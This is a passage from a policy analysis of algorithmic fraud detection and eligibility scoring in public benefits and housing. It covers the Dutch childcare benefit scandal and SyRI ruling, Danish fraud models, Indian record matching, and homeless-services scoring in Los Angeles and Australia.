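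Parliament had itself demanded tougher action after 2013, when the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. Parliament also received late, incomplete and incorrect information about childcare benefit. The 2020 committee could not properly assess parliament's part in the affair because this was outside its mandate. A later committee did so in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), a broader report on fraud policy. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the later committee found that the government had acted illegally and that MPs and the press had created hype about fraud.

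Outside supervisors were slow. The ombudsman opened an investigation into the office's risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December. The data protection authority published its report more than three years after the first tip. By the time it reported discrimination, the office had removed the nationality indicator and the cabinet had abolished all-or-nothing repayment, so the finding came too late to protect anyone from either practice.

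### The courts

A parent who went to court usually faced the same strict rule. The Council of State applied it from 2011 until October 2019, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. The benefits office took each ruling as permission to continue and soon extended the rule to minor paperwork errors, which the court also allowed. The Tweede Kamer committee concluded that the office and the court had reinforced each other for years. It especially criticized judges for reasoning away the principle of proportionality, which should have protected parents.

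Most lower courts followed the Council of State. *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) describes judges who saw little room for leniency even when they thought the outcome was disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the Council's strict approach. Lower courts could therefore rule differently, although a higher court could overturn the result.

Schuurmans (2021), a law professor and deputy judge, reports that parents withdrew 21.2% of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1% at the hearing or afterwards. Some may have withdrawn because the office had given them what they wanted. But the figures shocked Schuurmans, because easy access to the courts is a point of pride in Dutch administrative law.

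The Council of State's judges at first objected to parliament's criticism. Van Ettekoven (2021), who headed the judicial division, replied that it was highly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the legal work of the highest administrative court. The division nevertheless agreed to review its own role under the supervision of an outside committee, and published *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021) that November. In a letter to parliament, the Council of State apologised for having applied the strict line too long and said that the parents had deserved better legal protection.

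Few courts examine their own past rulings like this, and the exercise matters for any appeal system. Every parent had the right to appeal to independent judges, but an appeal could correct only departures from the rule, and the rule itself caused the harm. Housing applicants will face the same problem if an office removes from its waiting list everyone who misses one letter, and the tribunal checks only whether the letter was sent.

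### SyRI and the secret model

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled on another Dutch fraud detection system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI). This legal and technical framework let municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and other bodies combine their records to find possible fraud. Rechtbank Den Haag's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 categories of data that the bodies could use, including work, debts, taxes, education, health insurance and housing.

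At the start of a SyRI project, a data processor replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the combined files through a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator, more for rarer ones, and flagged any person or address above a threshold. The processor then restored the identities of those flagged, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided which deserved a "risk report". As an example of a suspicious pattern, the government cited several people at one address receiving housing allowance for a different address. Risk reports could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the people concerned. The government said it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

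Civil society groups, a trade union and two individuals asked the court to end the system. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for purposes such as the economic wellbeing of the country, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the government could use new technology for it. The law failed the test of proportionality, for these reasons:

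- It did not say which facts could point to fraud, how the model worked or how anyone had validated it.
- People could not find out whether the system had processed their data correctly, or easily defend themselves against a risk report.
- The bodies that wanted the data decided for themselves whether they needed it, and no independent party reviewed a whole project in advance.

The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used self-learning algorithms, while the government said it compared existing records using a simple decision tree. The government refused to disclose the model or its indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore said it was "unable to assess the correctness of the position of the State". It assumed that SyRI did not yet use self-learning methods, but noted that the law allowed them.

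The court found a risk that SyRI would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, but did not find that it had discriminated. It also found that no one could tell from the law whether the government had dealt with that risk. The inspectorate's human check for errors was not enough, because its method was secret too. The government lost partly because it had withheld evidence that might have supported its case.

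In the SyRI judgment, the court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate", which leaves room for a risk model that only an independent inspector can examine. Housing offices also worry that people would game a system whose details were public. The judgment does not directly cover housing scores, but a council that kept its formula from both applicants and inspectors would have a weak case that the formula was fair.

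Parliament could have raised these objections much earlier. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, it approved the SyRI law in 2014 without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority. When a newspaper later asked several legislators about the law, they had trouble remembering their involvement.

### How much harm came from the algorithm

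Official findings put most of the blame for the childcare scandal on factors other than the algorithm, although the scandal is often cited as a case of an algorithm ruining lives. The committee of the Tweede Kamer blamed the legislature, the administration and the courts. Experts from the Council of Europe called for an overhaul of Dutch legislation, its implementation and case law, according to DutchNews' *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings* (2021). The committee's conclusion is weaker evidence about the algorithm's role than it seems, because its mandate excluded risk profiles. The data protection authority studied the model but not what happened to the families afterwards. Neither inquiry therefore established how many of the ruined families the model had selected.

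The dates support the view that the law and its enforcement caused most of the harm. The office adopted all-or-nothing repayment after the 2009 advice, and the Council of State was upholding it by 2011, two years before the model came into use. The group cases began with tips from the police, health inspectors or other tax departments rather than with the model. According to the tax administration, CAF staff sometimes looked up parents' risk scores but did not use them to choose cases.

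If the model sent staff 100 claims a month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, it selected about 8,400 in total. DutchNews reported that the 2024 inquiry counted tens of thousands of parents whom officials had accused of fraud. The model's selections could not account for that many, even if every one had led to a false accusation. This estimate is rough because the figure of 100 comes from one employee, and the office described a threshold that could have let more claims through.

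If the office had picked claims at random but kept all-or-nothing repayment and the negligence label, the mother who was €200 short would still have owed €9,000. If it had kept the biased model but made repayment proportional, she would have faced a delay, a request for documents and a bill for €180.

The model still did harm of its own. It made foreign parents more likely to be checked, and under all-or-nothing repayment a check could be ruinous. The strict rule probably also affected what the model learned. If staff had recorded claims with small paperwork errors as incorrect, the model would have learned to flag people who struggle with paperwork, and the office would then have found more of the errors it punished so heavily. The inquiries did not test this, but an auditor of a similar system should.

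### What changed afterwards

The Council of State abandoned all-or-nothing repayment on 23 October 2019, and the cabinet introduced proportional repayment on 25 December. The SyRI judgment left the provisions governing the system without legal force. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality, and a further €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist. The finance ministry had already accepted the findings on nationality, as the state secretary recalled in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they probably mattered more as a public finding of fault than as a deterrent.

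From the end of 2020, the government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. Compensation can repay a wrongly reclaimed benefit, but it is a poor remedy for years in poverty or the loss of a home.

The 2024 inquiry, which published its findings on 26 February, warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they regarded people's constitutional rights. The outgoing cabinet left the full reply to its successor, which sent it on 5 December (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2024).

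The national government also opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, where public bodies describe the systems they use, what the systems are for and the role of human staff. This addresses part of the SyRI court's complaint about secrecy. But when the register opened, the law did not generally require public bodies to publish this information. They also write their own entries, which can be misleading, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check was.

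Even a complete and accurate register would have covered only part of the childcare scandal. An entry for the risk model might have listed nationality as an indicator, and someone might have objected years earlier. It would not have included all-or-nothing repayment, the negligence label or the 80/20 assumption, because none of these was an algorithm. A register entry for a housing score would be more useful to applicants if it also covered how staff use the score, what an applicant can lose because of one missing document, and who can make exceptions.

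## Outside investigations of closed systems: Denmark and India

Journalists and campaign groups have to work out how a closed system operates from what officials release, publish or tell them because, unlike the Dutch inquiries, they cannot question ministers under oath or inspect a benefit office's computers. Information requests can produce manuals, model descriptions and statistics, often partly blacked out. Tenders describe what a government wanted to buy, which may differ from what the supplier delivered. Officials can explain in interviews how they use the results, and court files sometimes contain figures that a government would not otherwise have published.

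Investigators have used these methods to examine fraud checks in Denmark and welfare databases in two Indian states. Most of the evidence concerns benefits, pensions and food rather than housing. But the systems rely on facts that housing offices also use, such as who lives at an address and whether a family owns a car.

### The Danish benefits agency

Udbetaling Danmark pays pensions, child benefits, parental leave benefits and housing benefit, and about half of Danish adults receive payments from it. Its Joint Data Unit, set up in 2015, links public registers and runs models that pick out payments for checking. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) is the fullest outside account of these models. Amnesty worked on it from May 2022 to April 2024, held 34 interviews and two focus groups, and sent information requests to the agency, the employment ministry, the data protection authority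 and four municipalities. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports shared documents they had obtained earlier.

In January 2024 Amnesty proposed auditing the models together with the agency's data scientists. The agency refused, because the data were sensitive and knowing about the models would help people evade the checks. It released redacted documents on four of the about 60 models it was reportedly using in 2019. The redactions hide many of the inputs and every input's weight. None of the four models checks housing benefit.

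Amnesty also asked for totals by demographic group, which would have let it test for discrimination without seeing anyone's file. The agency replied that it did not hold the demographic data and that it constantly overwrote its list of high-risk cases. When Amnesty asked how well the models performed, the agency wrote that it had used evaluation metrics during development but had not documented them. Missing records are a more serious obstacle than secrecy, because even an inquiry with full legal powers could not recover them.

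### How the models choose people

Single parents and single pensioners in Denmark can receive extra money, so the agency wants to find those who have an undeclared partner. The model for this is called "Really Single". Its known inputs include income, marital status, earlier cohabitation, length of stay in the area, and the size and number of rooms of the home. It uses a method called an isolation forest, which works roughly like this:

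1. The software picks an input at random, such as floor area, and divides the recipients at a random value.
2. It keeps dividing each group in the same way until every person is alone.
3. It repeats the whole process many times and counts how many divisions it took, on average, to separate each person from the rest.
4. It ranks people who need few divisions as the most unusual.

The procedure needs many divisions to separate a widow in an ordinary two-room flat from the thousands of people like her, but only a few to separate someone who shares two rooms with seven other adults. It does not measure fraud. The agency assumes that people in unusual homes are more likely to have an undeclared partner, and it can test that assumption only by investigating them.

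Officials told Amnesty that "far too many residents" for the size of a home would be a sign of fraud. In many housing allocation schemes, overcrowding earns an applicant extra priority, so one office can treat a record as evidence of need while another treats the same record as a sign of fraud. The record may also be wrong, since the officials said the buildings register contained many mistakes, often because owners had not reported changes.

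Unusual households are also more common in some groups. Amnesty cites Danish research in which 3% of older people from the majority population lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. So a model that flags unusual households could flag minorities more often, even without data on ethnicity. Amnesty could not show that this happens, because it never got the figures.

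The "Model Abroad" is used to find pensioners who have left Denmark without telling the agency. It estimates the strength of a person's ties to other countries from facts such as citizenship, entries and exits, property and bank accounts. According to the documents, staff then concentrate on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination. The agency replied that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad, that the model selects only people whose ties to Denmark are weak or absent, and that citizenship alone never counts as more than a weak foreign tie. If that is correct, foreign citizenship alone cannot get someone selected, but it can still affect the outcome for a person near the threshold. The director of the Dutch benefits office defended its use of nationality in much the same way.

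A third model, for parental leave benefits, is meant to detect fictitious jobs. Its developers trained it on about 30 fraudulent claims, all from 2016. If six of those 30 claimants had worked for a relative's company, that would be 20% of the sample, but the true share among fraudsters could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. With so few cases, the model may have learned mostly the peculiarities of that year's fraud. The fourth model is meant to flag unusual patterns of sick leave, but the redactions hide nearly all its inputs.

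Reconstructing a system from partial documents also leads to mistakes. Amnesty gives the number of training cases as 25 in one place and roughly 30 in another. It describes "Really Single" once as learning from labelled past cases and once as learning without them, which is how an isolation forest normally works. These mistakes don't affect Amnesty's main argument, but they are a reason to treat the finer details with care.

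### From a flag to a decision

Being flagged does not stop a person's payments. The software ranks the selected people by how much "wonder" they deserve, a literal translation of the agency's term. The control team requests cases from this list, and staff decide which ones justify an investigation. A caseworker then gathers evidence and hears the recipient's side, and the recipient can appeal the decision. For some benefits, the investigators work for the municipality.

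The agency gave Amnesty these figures for 2023:

| Check | Cases requested | Investigations opened | Payments stopped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared partners | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| Undeclared moves abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Parental leave benefits | 491 | 207 | 72 |

Amnesty concludes that 54% of the investigations into undeclared partners led to no action, as did almost 90% of those into moves abroad. The agency had warned against this calculation because some decisions made in 2023 came from investigations opened earlier, and some investigations opened in 2023 were still running. The percentages are reliable only if the number of cases was fairly steady from year to year. For moves abroad, the gap between 351 investigations and 36 decisions is probably too large for timing alone to explain.

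Staff in the Netherlands could not see why the model had selected a claim, but the table shows that Danish staff at least rejected many of the software's choices. They declined to investigate 160 of the 511 cases on moves abroad and 284 of the 491 parental leave cases.

It is harder to judge whether the models work well, because that depends on how many pensioners have moved abroad without declaring it. If one in a thousand has, a method that is right one time in ten is a hundred times better than checking people at random, but if one in ten has, it is no better. A random sample of pensioners would give an estimate of the rate, but neither side cites one. An official in Copenhagen's control unit told Amnesty that the cases the agency sent usually involved no fraud, while the agency's own control team wanted more cases from the models.

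The agency's approach to fairness has a similar gap. Officials said they tried to keep the true positive rate, the share of real fraud and error that a model finds, roughly equal across groups. Suppose a model finds 50 of 100 real cases in each of two groups, but wrongly flags 100 people in the first and 400 in the second. The model passes this test, although innocent people in the second group may face far more investigations. It is also unclear how the agency can run the test if it holds no demographic data.

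Recipients learn little about how the agency chose them. Copenhagen's standard letter says that the person has been "selected in a registry comparison" and invites them to send evidence such as a lease or bank statements. An official said that people often phone to ask what the phrase means. Danish law does not require the letter to mention an algorithm.

Human investigators make mistakes too. Vejen municipality concluded from Annette Hansen's Facebook posts that she lived with her boyfriend, and told her to repay 12,500 kroner. The national appeals board overturned the decision because the two were not in a marriage-like relationship. Amnesty's account of her case does not mention a model, and its other personal stories mostly concern letters, interviews and home visits. Amnesty had trouble finding people willing to talk about being investigated, so it could not trace a family's case from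 a model's flag to a wrongly stopped payment.

### The agency's reply

Udbetaling Danmark (2024) answered in a statement from its board to the employment minister on 28 November, two weeks after Amnesty published. The board said that Amnesty had based much of its criticism on factual errors, and had done so knowingly, since the agency had tried to correct them in meetings and letters. It made these points:

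- **Data.** The Joint Data Unit uses nine registers from five public authorities, along with the agency's own systems. It has no legal power to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, and does not use them. Citizenship is not sensitive data. It takes nothing from social media, phone companies or private data suppliers, does not track people's locations, and does not use private detectives.
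- **Methods.** The unit uses machine learning but fully understands and controls the processing, so there is no "black box". It does not predict future behaviour, and its checks are not social scoring, a practice that European law bans.
- **Decisions.** No authority may stop or reduce a benefit automatically. Staff investigate every case, hear the recipient and explain how to appeal.
- **Proportionality.** In the check for moves abroad, software first removes 98% of pensioners, which it can do only by processing their data. The 36 decisions in 2023 were worth 9.2 million kroner, and the same check had found 12.5 million by mid-November 2024.
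- **Oversight.** The bodies that commission its work supervise the agency, the appeals board and the data protection authority follow it, and internal and external auditors examine it. A parliamentary committee received a fuller explanation in confidence in August 2023.

The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different things. The Joint Data Unit may take nothing from Facebook, but the agency had confirmed to Amnesty that caseworkers may look at public profiles when handling a case. Amnesty lists health data from Denmark's regions among the linked registers, while the board says the unit uses people's contacts with municipalities and regions as evidence of where they are. Since the regions run the hospitals, the register may show that a person visited one but not why. That would be less intrusive than Amnesty implies, though many people would still want to keep a hospital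 visit private.

The reply on oversight is less convincing. ATP, a pension institution, supplies all of Udbetaling Danmark's staff and its computer systems, designs the checks and writes the data guidelines. Officials told Amnesty that the board could do little about those guidelines. The ministry said it could not instruct the agency on how to process cases, although it considers the oversight adequate. The data protection authority said it relied largely on complaints, and people who do not know that a model selected them are unlikely to complain.

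The savings of 9.2 million kroner are also an estimate. The board describes them as money the agency will no longer pay out wrongly, so the figure depends on how long the payments would otherwise have continued. The savings average about 256,000 kroner per decision.

### Corrections and figures since 2024

In April 2024 a journalist asked the agency for its impact assessment of six checks that use artificial intelligence. The agency released parts of it, but first added the word "can" to several headings that it considered wrong. The official who wrote the assessment had been misinformed, and the agency also withheld some of the resulting errors, arguing that incorrect information was irrelevant.

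The parliamentary ombudsman rejected this reasoning in February 2025 and found significant errors in the agency's handling of the request (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger*, 2025). An authority must release a document as it stands and may attach an explanation. Since the incorrect facts were in the final assessment, the agency had relied on them when it judged the risks to citizens, and the public needed to be able to check that. The agency released the incorrect facts in March.

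The ombudsman did not criticise the agency for withholding its search criteria, such as which facts about other people count when it checks whether someone is single, because he accepted that publishing them would help people evade the check. Outsiders in Denmark can therefore find out that an assessment contained errors, but not exactly what makes the agency suspect a household. The Dutch court that struck down SyRI was less willing to accept secrecy without independent review.

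The Joint Data Unit has remained a large source of cases. *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*, by KL, the association of Danish municipalities, counts 20,123 cases handled by municipal control units in 2025. Of these, 33% came from the Joint Data Unit, 48% from the municipalities' own departments and 10% from anonymous tips. KL puts the total financial effect at 568 million kroner, but 440 million of that is expected future savings and only 111 million is repayment claims.

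There would be less need for such investigations if agencies checked entitlement when people apply and when their circumstances change, instead of searching for mistakes afterwards. Eiriksson (2019) recommended this approach in *Udbetaling Danmarks systematiske overvågning*. A housing office has even more reason to follow it, because it cannot easily take back a home it has allocated.

### Record matching in Telangana

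The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to combine residents' data from many government databases and judge whether they qualify for welfare. Officials call the combined profile a "golden record". A January 2024 Al Jazeera investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, found that the system had wrongly labelled poor families as car owners and denied them subsidised food.

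In a technical account of such software, Amnesty International (2024) calls record matching "entity resolution". Telangana bought its software from a company called Posidex and has not published the formula, but record matching generally works in these steps:

1. **Cleaning.** The software puts names, dates and addresses into a common format.
2. **Grouping.** It compares only entries that share something, such as a district or the first letters of a surname, because comparing every pair would take too long.
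3. **Comparison.** It scores how similar two entries are on each field. "Mohammed" and "Mohd" might get a high score for the name, and two different house numbers a low one.
4. **Decision.** It combines the scores and treats two entries as the same person if the total is above a threshold.
5. **Merging.** It attaches the facts from both entries to one profile.
6. **Eligibility.** A rule then reads the profile and might, for example, exclude anyone with a car.

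A low matching threshold links the records of strangers with similar names, while a high one fails to link one person's records if the name is spelled differently. Either error is hard to see at the last step, where an official sees only a record that the family owns a car. A family can lose its food benefits because of someone else's car, even if the rule is reasonable and the vehicle register is accurate.

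Even a small error rate can produce many false flags. Suppose 1,020,000 families apply for help and 20,000 of them own a car. The software finds 90% of the owners, which is 18,000 families. It also wrongly matches 1% of the other million families to somebody else's car, which is 10,000 families. About 36% of the 28,000 flagged families have no car.

The supplier could truthfully say that the software was right about 98.8% of families, since it classified 1,008,000 of the 1,020,000 correctly. But an official deciding whether to cancel a card needs to know what share of the flags are false. That share is high because people without cars outnumber owners by fifty to one. If a stricter threshold cut the wrong matches to 0.1% but found only 70% of the owners, 1,000 of the 15,000 flags would be false, or about 7%, and 4,000 more car owners would receive help.

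The state could also keep the first threshold and visit all 28,000 flagged families, less than 3% of the applicants, before cancelling anything. Denmark's check for moves abroad seems to have had a much higher share of false flags than this example, but a pensioner it flagged kept receiving money during the investigation. The harm from a false match depends heavily on whether officials investigate before or after they stop the payment.

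### Re-checking the cancelled cards

According to Al Jazeera, the state of Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications between 2014 and 2019, all without notice. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a local business. The database wrongly listed the family as owning a car. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that she had been waiting more than seven years for her rations. Officials trusted the algorithm over her, and when they finally accepted the error, they refused her for another reason.

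In April 2022, in a case brought by the activist S.Q. Masood, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to re-check the cancelled cards in the field. Al Jazeera reported that 491,899 people applied for a re-check and that officials had processed 205,734 applications by July. They found 15,471 of those applicants eligible, or 7.5%.

The 15,471 figure is a minimum. It leaves out wrongly excluded families that did not apply, perhaps because they had moved, had not heard of the re-check or had given up on the office that had refused them. It also leaves out applications that officials had not yet processed. If 7.5% of the pending applications were also eligible, the total would be about 37,000. If some officials consulted the same database instead of visiting the families, they could have repeated the original error.

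The 7.5% figure is harder to interpret. The error rate among all cancelled cards could be lower, because families who knew they qualified had the most reason to apply. It could also be higher if the poorest families were the least able to apply. A family that qualified in 2016 might also have had a higher income by 2022, in which case the re-check would count the old cancellation as correct.

A random sample would avoid most of these problems. Officials could pick 1,000 cancelled cards at random, visit each family, and ask about its circumstances when its card was cancelled. They could then estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. They would also have to record the families they could not find, since leaving them out would bring back the same bias. A sample would cost far less than processing half a million applications, but it would restore few cards, so the families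 who had lost them would still need a way to apply.

Telangana kept using the system. In January 2024, The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* reported that the system would also screen applications for new cards.

### Living pensioners recorded as dead in Haryana

Another Indian state, Haryana, began using a family database called Parivar Pehchan Patra in June 2020 to decide who qualifies for benefits. People aged 60 or over can receive a pension of 2,750 rupees a month if they and their spouse together earn at most 300,000 rupees a year. Al Jazeera's second investigation, also republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes a man named Chand whose pension stopped because the records listed him as dead. Six months later, he held a public procession, with a placard announcing that he was alive, to persuade officials of the mistake.

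Al Jazeera reported that Haryana had stopped 63,353 old-age pensions on the basis of the database and later found 44,050 of those people eligible, or 70%. This rate is not comparable to Telangana's 7.5%, because it is a share of the stopped pensions, while Telangana's is a share of the processed applications from people who had asked for a re-check.

Better matching software would not have prevented every such error. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* describes a man named Singh whose pension stopped after records listed him as dead, although it was his wife who had died. An official blamed the error on staff not updating an entry from Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, in the family database. Singh's son repeatedly missed work to visit government offices. A phone call or visit before the payment stopped would have caught the mistake, whatever its cause.

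Checking everyone's identity again is also risky. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, more than a million of nine million pensioners stopped receiving payments when the state required them to verify their identity through Aadhaar, according to Pulitzer Center's *In One Indian State, Tech Companies Gain, Elders Lose*.

### The case for automation

Telangana's government says the old system was worse. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official responsible for information technology, told Al Jazeera that in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and "led to corruption". This concern is serious, because an officer who decides alone whether a family is poor can ask for a bribe. But under Samagra Vedika, Bismillah Bee still had to persuade an officer, and she also had to overcome the information in the database.

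The state also cites the subsidies it has saved, but such figures usually count every cancelled card as a saving, even if the cancellation was wrong. In the example of the 28,000 flags, 36% of the reported saving would be food withheld from families entitled to it. Before claiming savings, a government should subtract the value of the cards it would have to restore after a proper field check.

A better argument for Haryana's system is that it can find eligible people without waiting for them to apply. The Haryana government (2023) told the state assembly that it had granted 39,175 old-age pensions between July 2022 and March 2023 by identifying eligible people in the family database and asking for their consent. Previously, applicants had to prove their residence with documents such as a ration card or an electricity bill. Many of the new pensioners would presumably have struggled with the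 paperwork or never applied.

Officials can thus use the same database to add people to a scheme and to remove them, but the risks differ. A false match that removes a pension may leave an old person without food for months, whereas one that offers a pension costs the state some money, and an official can catch it when the person gives consent. It would be reasonable to let software propose new recipients without other evidence, but to require a visit before it removes anyone. Adding people is riskier in housing, since each wrong offer deprives another family of a home.

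### Automated checks in housing schemes

Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) says media reports have blamed Samagra Vedika for excluding people from housing support, as well as food and income support. The counts of wrongful exclusion above cover only ration cards and pensions, so they cannot show how often families have lost a home this way.

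Telangana has run two large housing schemes in recent years. Under the earlier one, the state built two-bedroom flats and, in Hyderabad, allocated them to eligible applicants by computerised draw. Under the newer Indiramma scheme, it gives families money to build on their own land, and surveyors record applicants' circumstances in an app. A draw protects against favouritism only among the people who enter it. If record matching wrongly lists a family as owning a house, officials can remove the family before the draw, and nobody who audits the draw will notice.

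India's national rural housing scheme, which helps poor families build a permanent house, excludes households that own a three- or four-wheeled motor vehicle. A false car match of the kind that made families lose their rations could therefore also deny them a house. Applicants can register through a surveyor or on their own in an app called Awaas+. The app checks the applicant's face against Aadhaar and stores photographs of the present house and the building site, with the time and location.

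Face authentication prevents some fraud that record matching cannot, such as registering in another person's name. It compares one face with one stored picture, so its typical harmful error is to reject the right person. If it rejected 1% of genuine applicants, 10,000 in every million would need another way to register. Old people whose faces have changed since they enrolled might be rejected more often than others. India already uses similar checks for wages. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) mentions an attendance app that requires workers to submit two photographs a day or lose their pay.

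Photographs of houses can help officials detect families that already have a solid house, or surveyors who never visited. But if image-recognition software sorted the photographs, it might classify a mud house as brick because its one brick wall faced the camera. The family could then lose its place even if it lived exactly where the record says.

In the rural scheme, village assemblies review the lists of beneficiaries, and families can appeal. Neighbours are likely to know who owns a car or lives in a mud house, though they may also favour their friends. To catch false matches, the assembly needs to see the names the software removed and the reason for each removal. A list of only the remaining applicants would help it find ineligible families, but not eligible families who are missing.

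## Interviews and audits inside housing offices

Applicants and caseworkers know how people answer a housing office's questionnaire and what staff do when they disagree with a ranking. Researchers have gathered this knowledge through interviews and workshops. Government auditors can also compare the ranked list with the offers that staff made.

### Applicants and caseworkers on scoring

Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) is an early critical account of scoring homeless people in Los Angeles. Later researchers asked people about particular tools. Kuo and colleagues (2023) consulted service providers and homeless people about a tool already in use that, like Allegheny County's, ranks applicants using government records instead of a questionnaire. They used comicboarding, in which people respond to a system through comic strips. According to Moon and Guha, the participants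 doubted that administrative records were a good basis for the model and questioned whether the events it predicted were good measures of need.

The second doubt was well founded, since Allegheny County's own figures later showed that for five years its score had barely predicted further homelessness. The *AI Failure Cards* workshops (2024) also brought together service providers and homeless people, to discuss how a deployed housing algorithm had failed. Such studies are still uncommon. Of the 57 papers on homelessness algorithms that Moon and Guha reviewed, only nine examined fairness or bias.

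In *Intermediation*, Tracey and Garcia (2024) studied how prioritisation works in practice in homeless services. The person between the client and the software matters most when a score relies on what people report about themselves. Suppose the cut-off is 8 points. Ruth's circumstances would earn 10, but she tells a stranger only enough to earn 7. Another applicant's circumstances would also earn 7, but his caseworker knows which answers carry points and encourages him to answer one question more generously, so he gets 8. He meets the cut-off and Ruth doesn't, although the software added up both forms correctly.

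If Ruth later tells the whole story to a caseworker she trusts, her score will rise to 10. Her record will then look the same as one in which a caseworker inflated the answers. An auditor can't tell the two apart without evidence from outside the form.

In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 policymakers who advise LAHSA, the Los Angeles agency that ran the system, or represent its leading service providers. Each interview lasted 60 to 75 minutes. Four of the 13 had worked as matchers or caseworkers, and two had been homeless. Three said that VI-SPDAT scores were inflated, and one of them spoke of "fluffed up" answers. Two said that some clients get lucky with a better caseworker. Another feared that if software did the matching, clients of agencies that neglect the database would miss out.

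### Replacing answers with documents

One of the 13 suggested filling in some answers from verifiable data, which would leave less room for coaching. But many applicants distrust the systems that do the verifying. Between April and August 2025, consultants interviewed 400 Black people who had experienced homelessness for the LA Civil Rights Department's *Racial Equity Audit and Study of City Services* (2026). Half were homeless and half lived in permanent supportive housing. The consultants had also held six focus groups, with veterans, older people and others. Respondents trusted benefit and verification systems least, and trusted reliable outreach teams more. Only 19.5% had been through a formal eviction, but some described losing their housing after a voucher was delayed or a benefit lapsed.

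These answers are about public services in general, not the housing score, and they cannot show whether other racial groups feel differently. Because of the even split, averages across all 400 do not describe homeless Black people in the city, most of whom have no supportive housing. Still, if an office replaces questions with checks, some applicants will probably see it as a change for the worse.

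The LA Civil Rights Department wants city agencies to phase out the most onerous demands for information. It also proposes that they share all their data on homeless people in one data warehouse. A shared record could save people from proving the same fact repeatedly, but a mistake in it would reach every agency at once.

Requiring documents also favours applicants who have help. In *Social housing* (2025), the Audit Office of New South Wales examined how the Australian state's housing department and three non-profit landlords allocate homes. The department's website lists 30 categories of evidence, and the auditors found that applicants with a support service were more likely to gather the evidence they needed and get onto the priority list. Others could not afford a specialist's report or gave up. An applicant under 80 with poor mobility generally needs a medical assessment to get priority,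 so a support worker who can arrange one helps her in roughly the same way that a coach helps a client in Los Angeles.

Much of this paperwork never leads to a home. In 2023–24 the state added 18,345 households to its register and housed 8,257. A household on the general list had about a 3% chance of getting a home that year, yet the application process does not clearly separate what it must prove from what a priority applicant must. Asking for little at first and checking the rest when a household nears the top of the list would be kinder and cheaper. The office would then have to hold the household's place while its documents arrive, or people would lose homes to slow paperwork at the last step instead of the first.

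### Gaming and the applicant's need to know

Los Angeles staff withhold some information about matching from clients. Johnston and colleagues report that staff do this to protect clients, manage their expectations and prevent them from "gaming" the system.

The worry about gaming is reasonable, since once people know which answers earn points, some will adjust the ones nobody can check. But keeping the scoring secret from clients doesn't prevent this while caseworkers know it. Secrecy limits gaming to clients whose caseworkers will coach them, and it puts an honest client with a cautious caseworker at a disadvantage she can't see.

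Other objections concern how clients would react to learning how long they had to wait. One policymaker thought people would be less willing to deal with the government if they knew it would take ten years to get anything. Another feared that a client who expected a home soon might stop seeing a mental health worker. A third said that a wrong estimate would break the client's trust. The interviews could not test these predictions, which came mostly from people who had never been clients. A person facing a ten-year wait also has good reason to look for housing elsewhere, but needs the estimate to make that choice. One policymaker who had doubts about telling clients their place in line admitted that "if I were homeless, then I would want to know".

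Maria Zavala's case shows how not knowing the rule can hurt an applicant. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, reported that she enrolled in the city's coordinated entry system in 2023 with her husband and three young children. For two years they lived in cars, closets, shelters and hotels. Her seven-year-old daughter became seriously ill and had several operations, and a non-profit told Zavala to send letters from the hospital. She says that the family's score then fell and that staff blamed the evaluation system.

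Zavala also says the questions covered the parents' health but not the children's. If so, the letters could not have raised the score, and somebody could have told her that before she collected them. She could then have argued that the questionnaire was wrong, which is objecting to the specification, not gaming it. The family eventually moved into an apartment it won in a separate city housing lottery.

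A housing office can publish some details of its scoring system and withhold others. Applicants need to know which circumstances count, what the form records about them, where the cut-off is and roughly how long people like them wait. Knowing the number of points for each unverifiable answer would help applicants game the system more than any of these details. If officials keep those points private, an independent reviewer should be able to check them for an applicant who disputes them.

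### San Francisco's cut-offs

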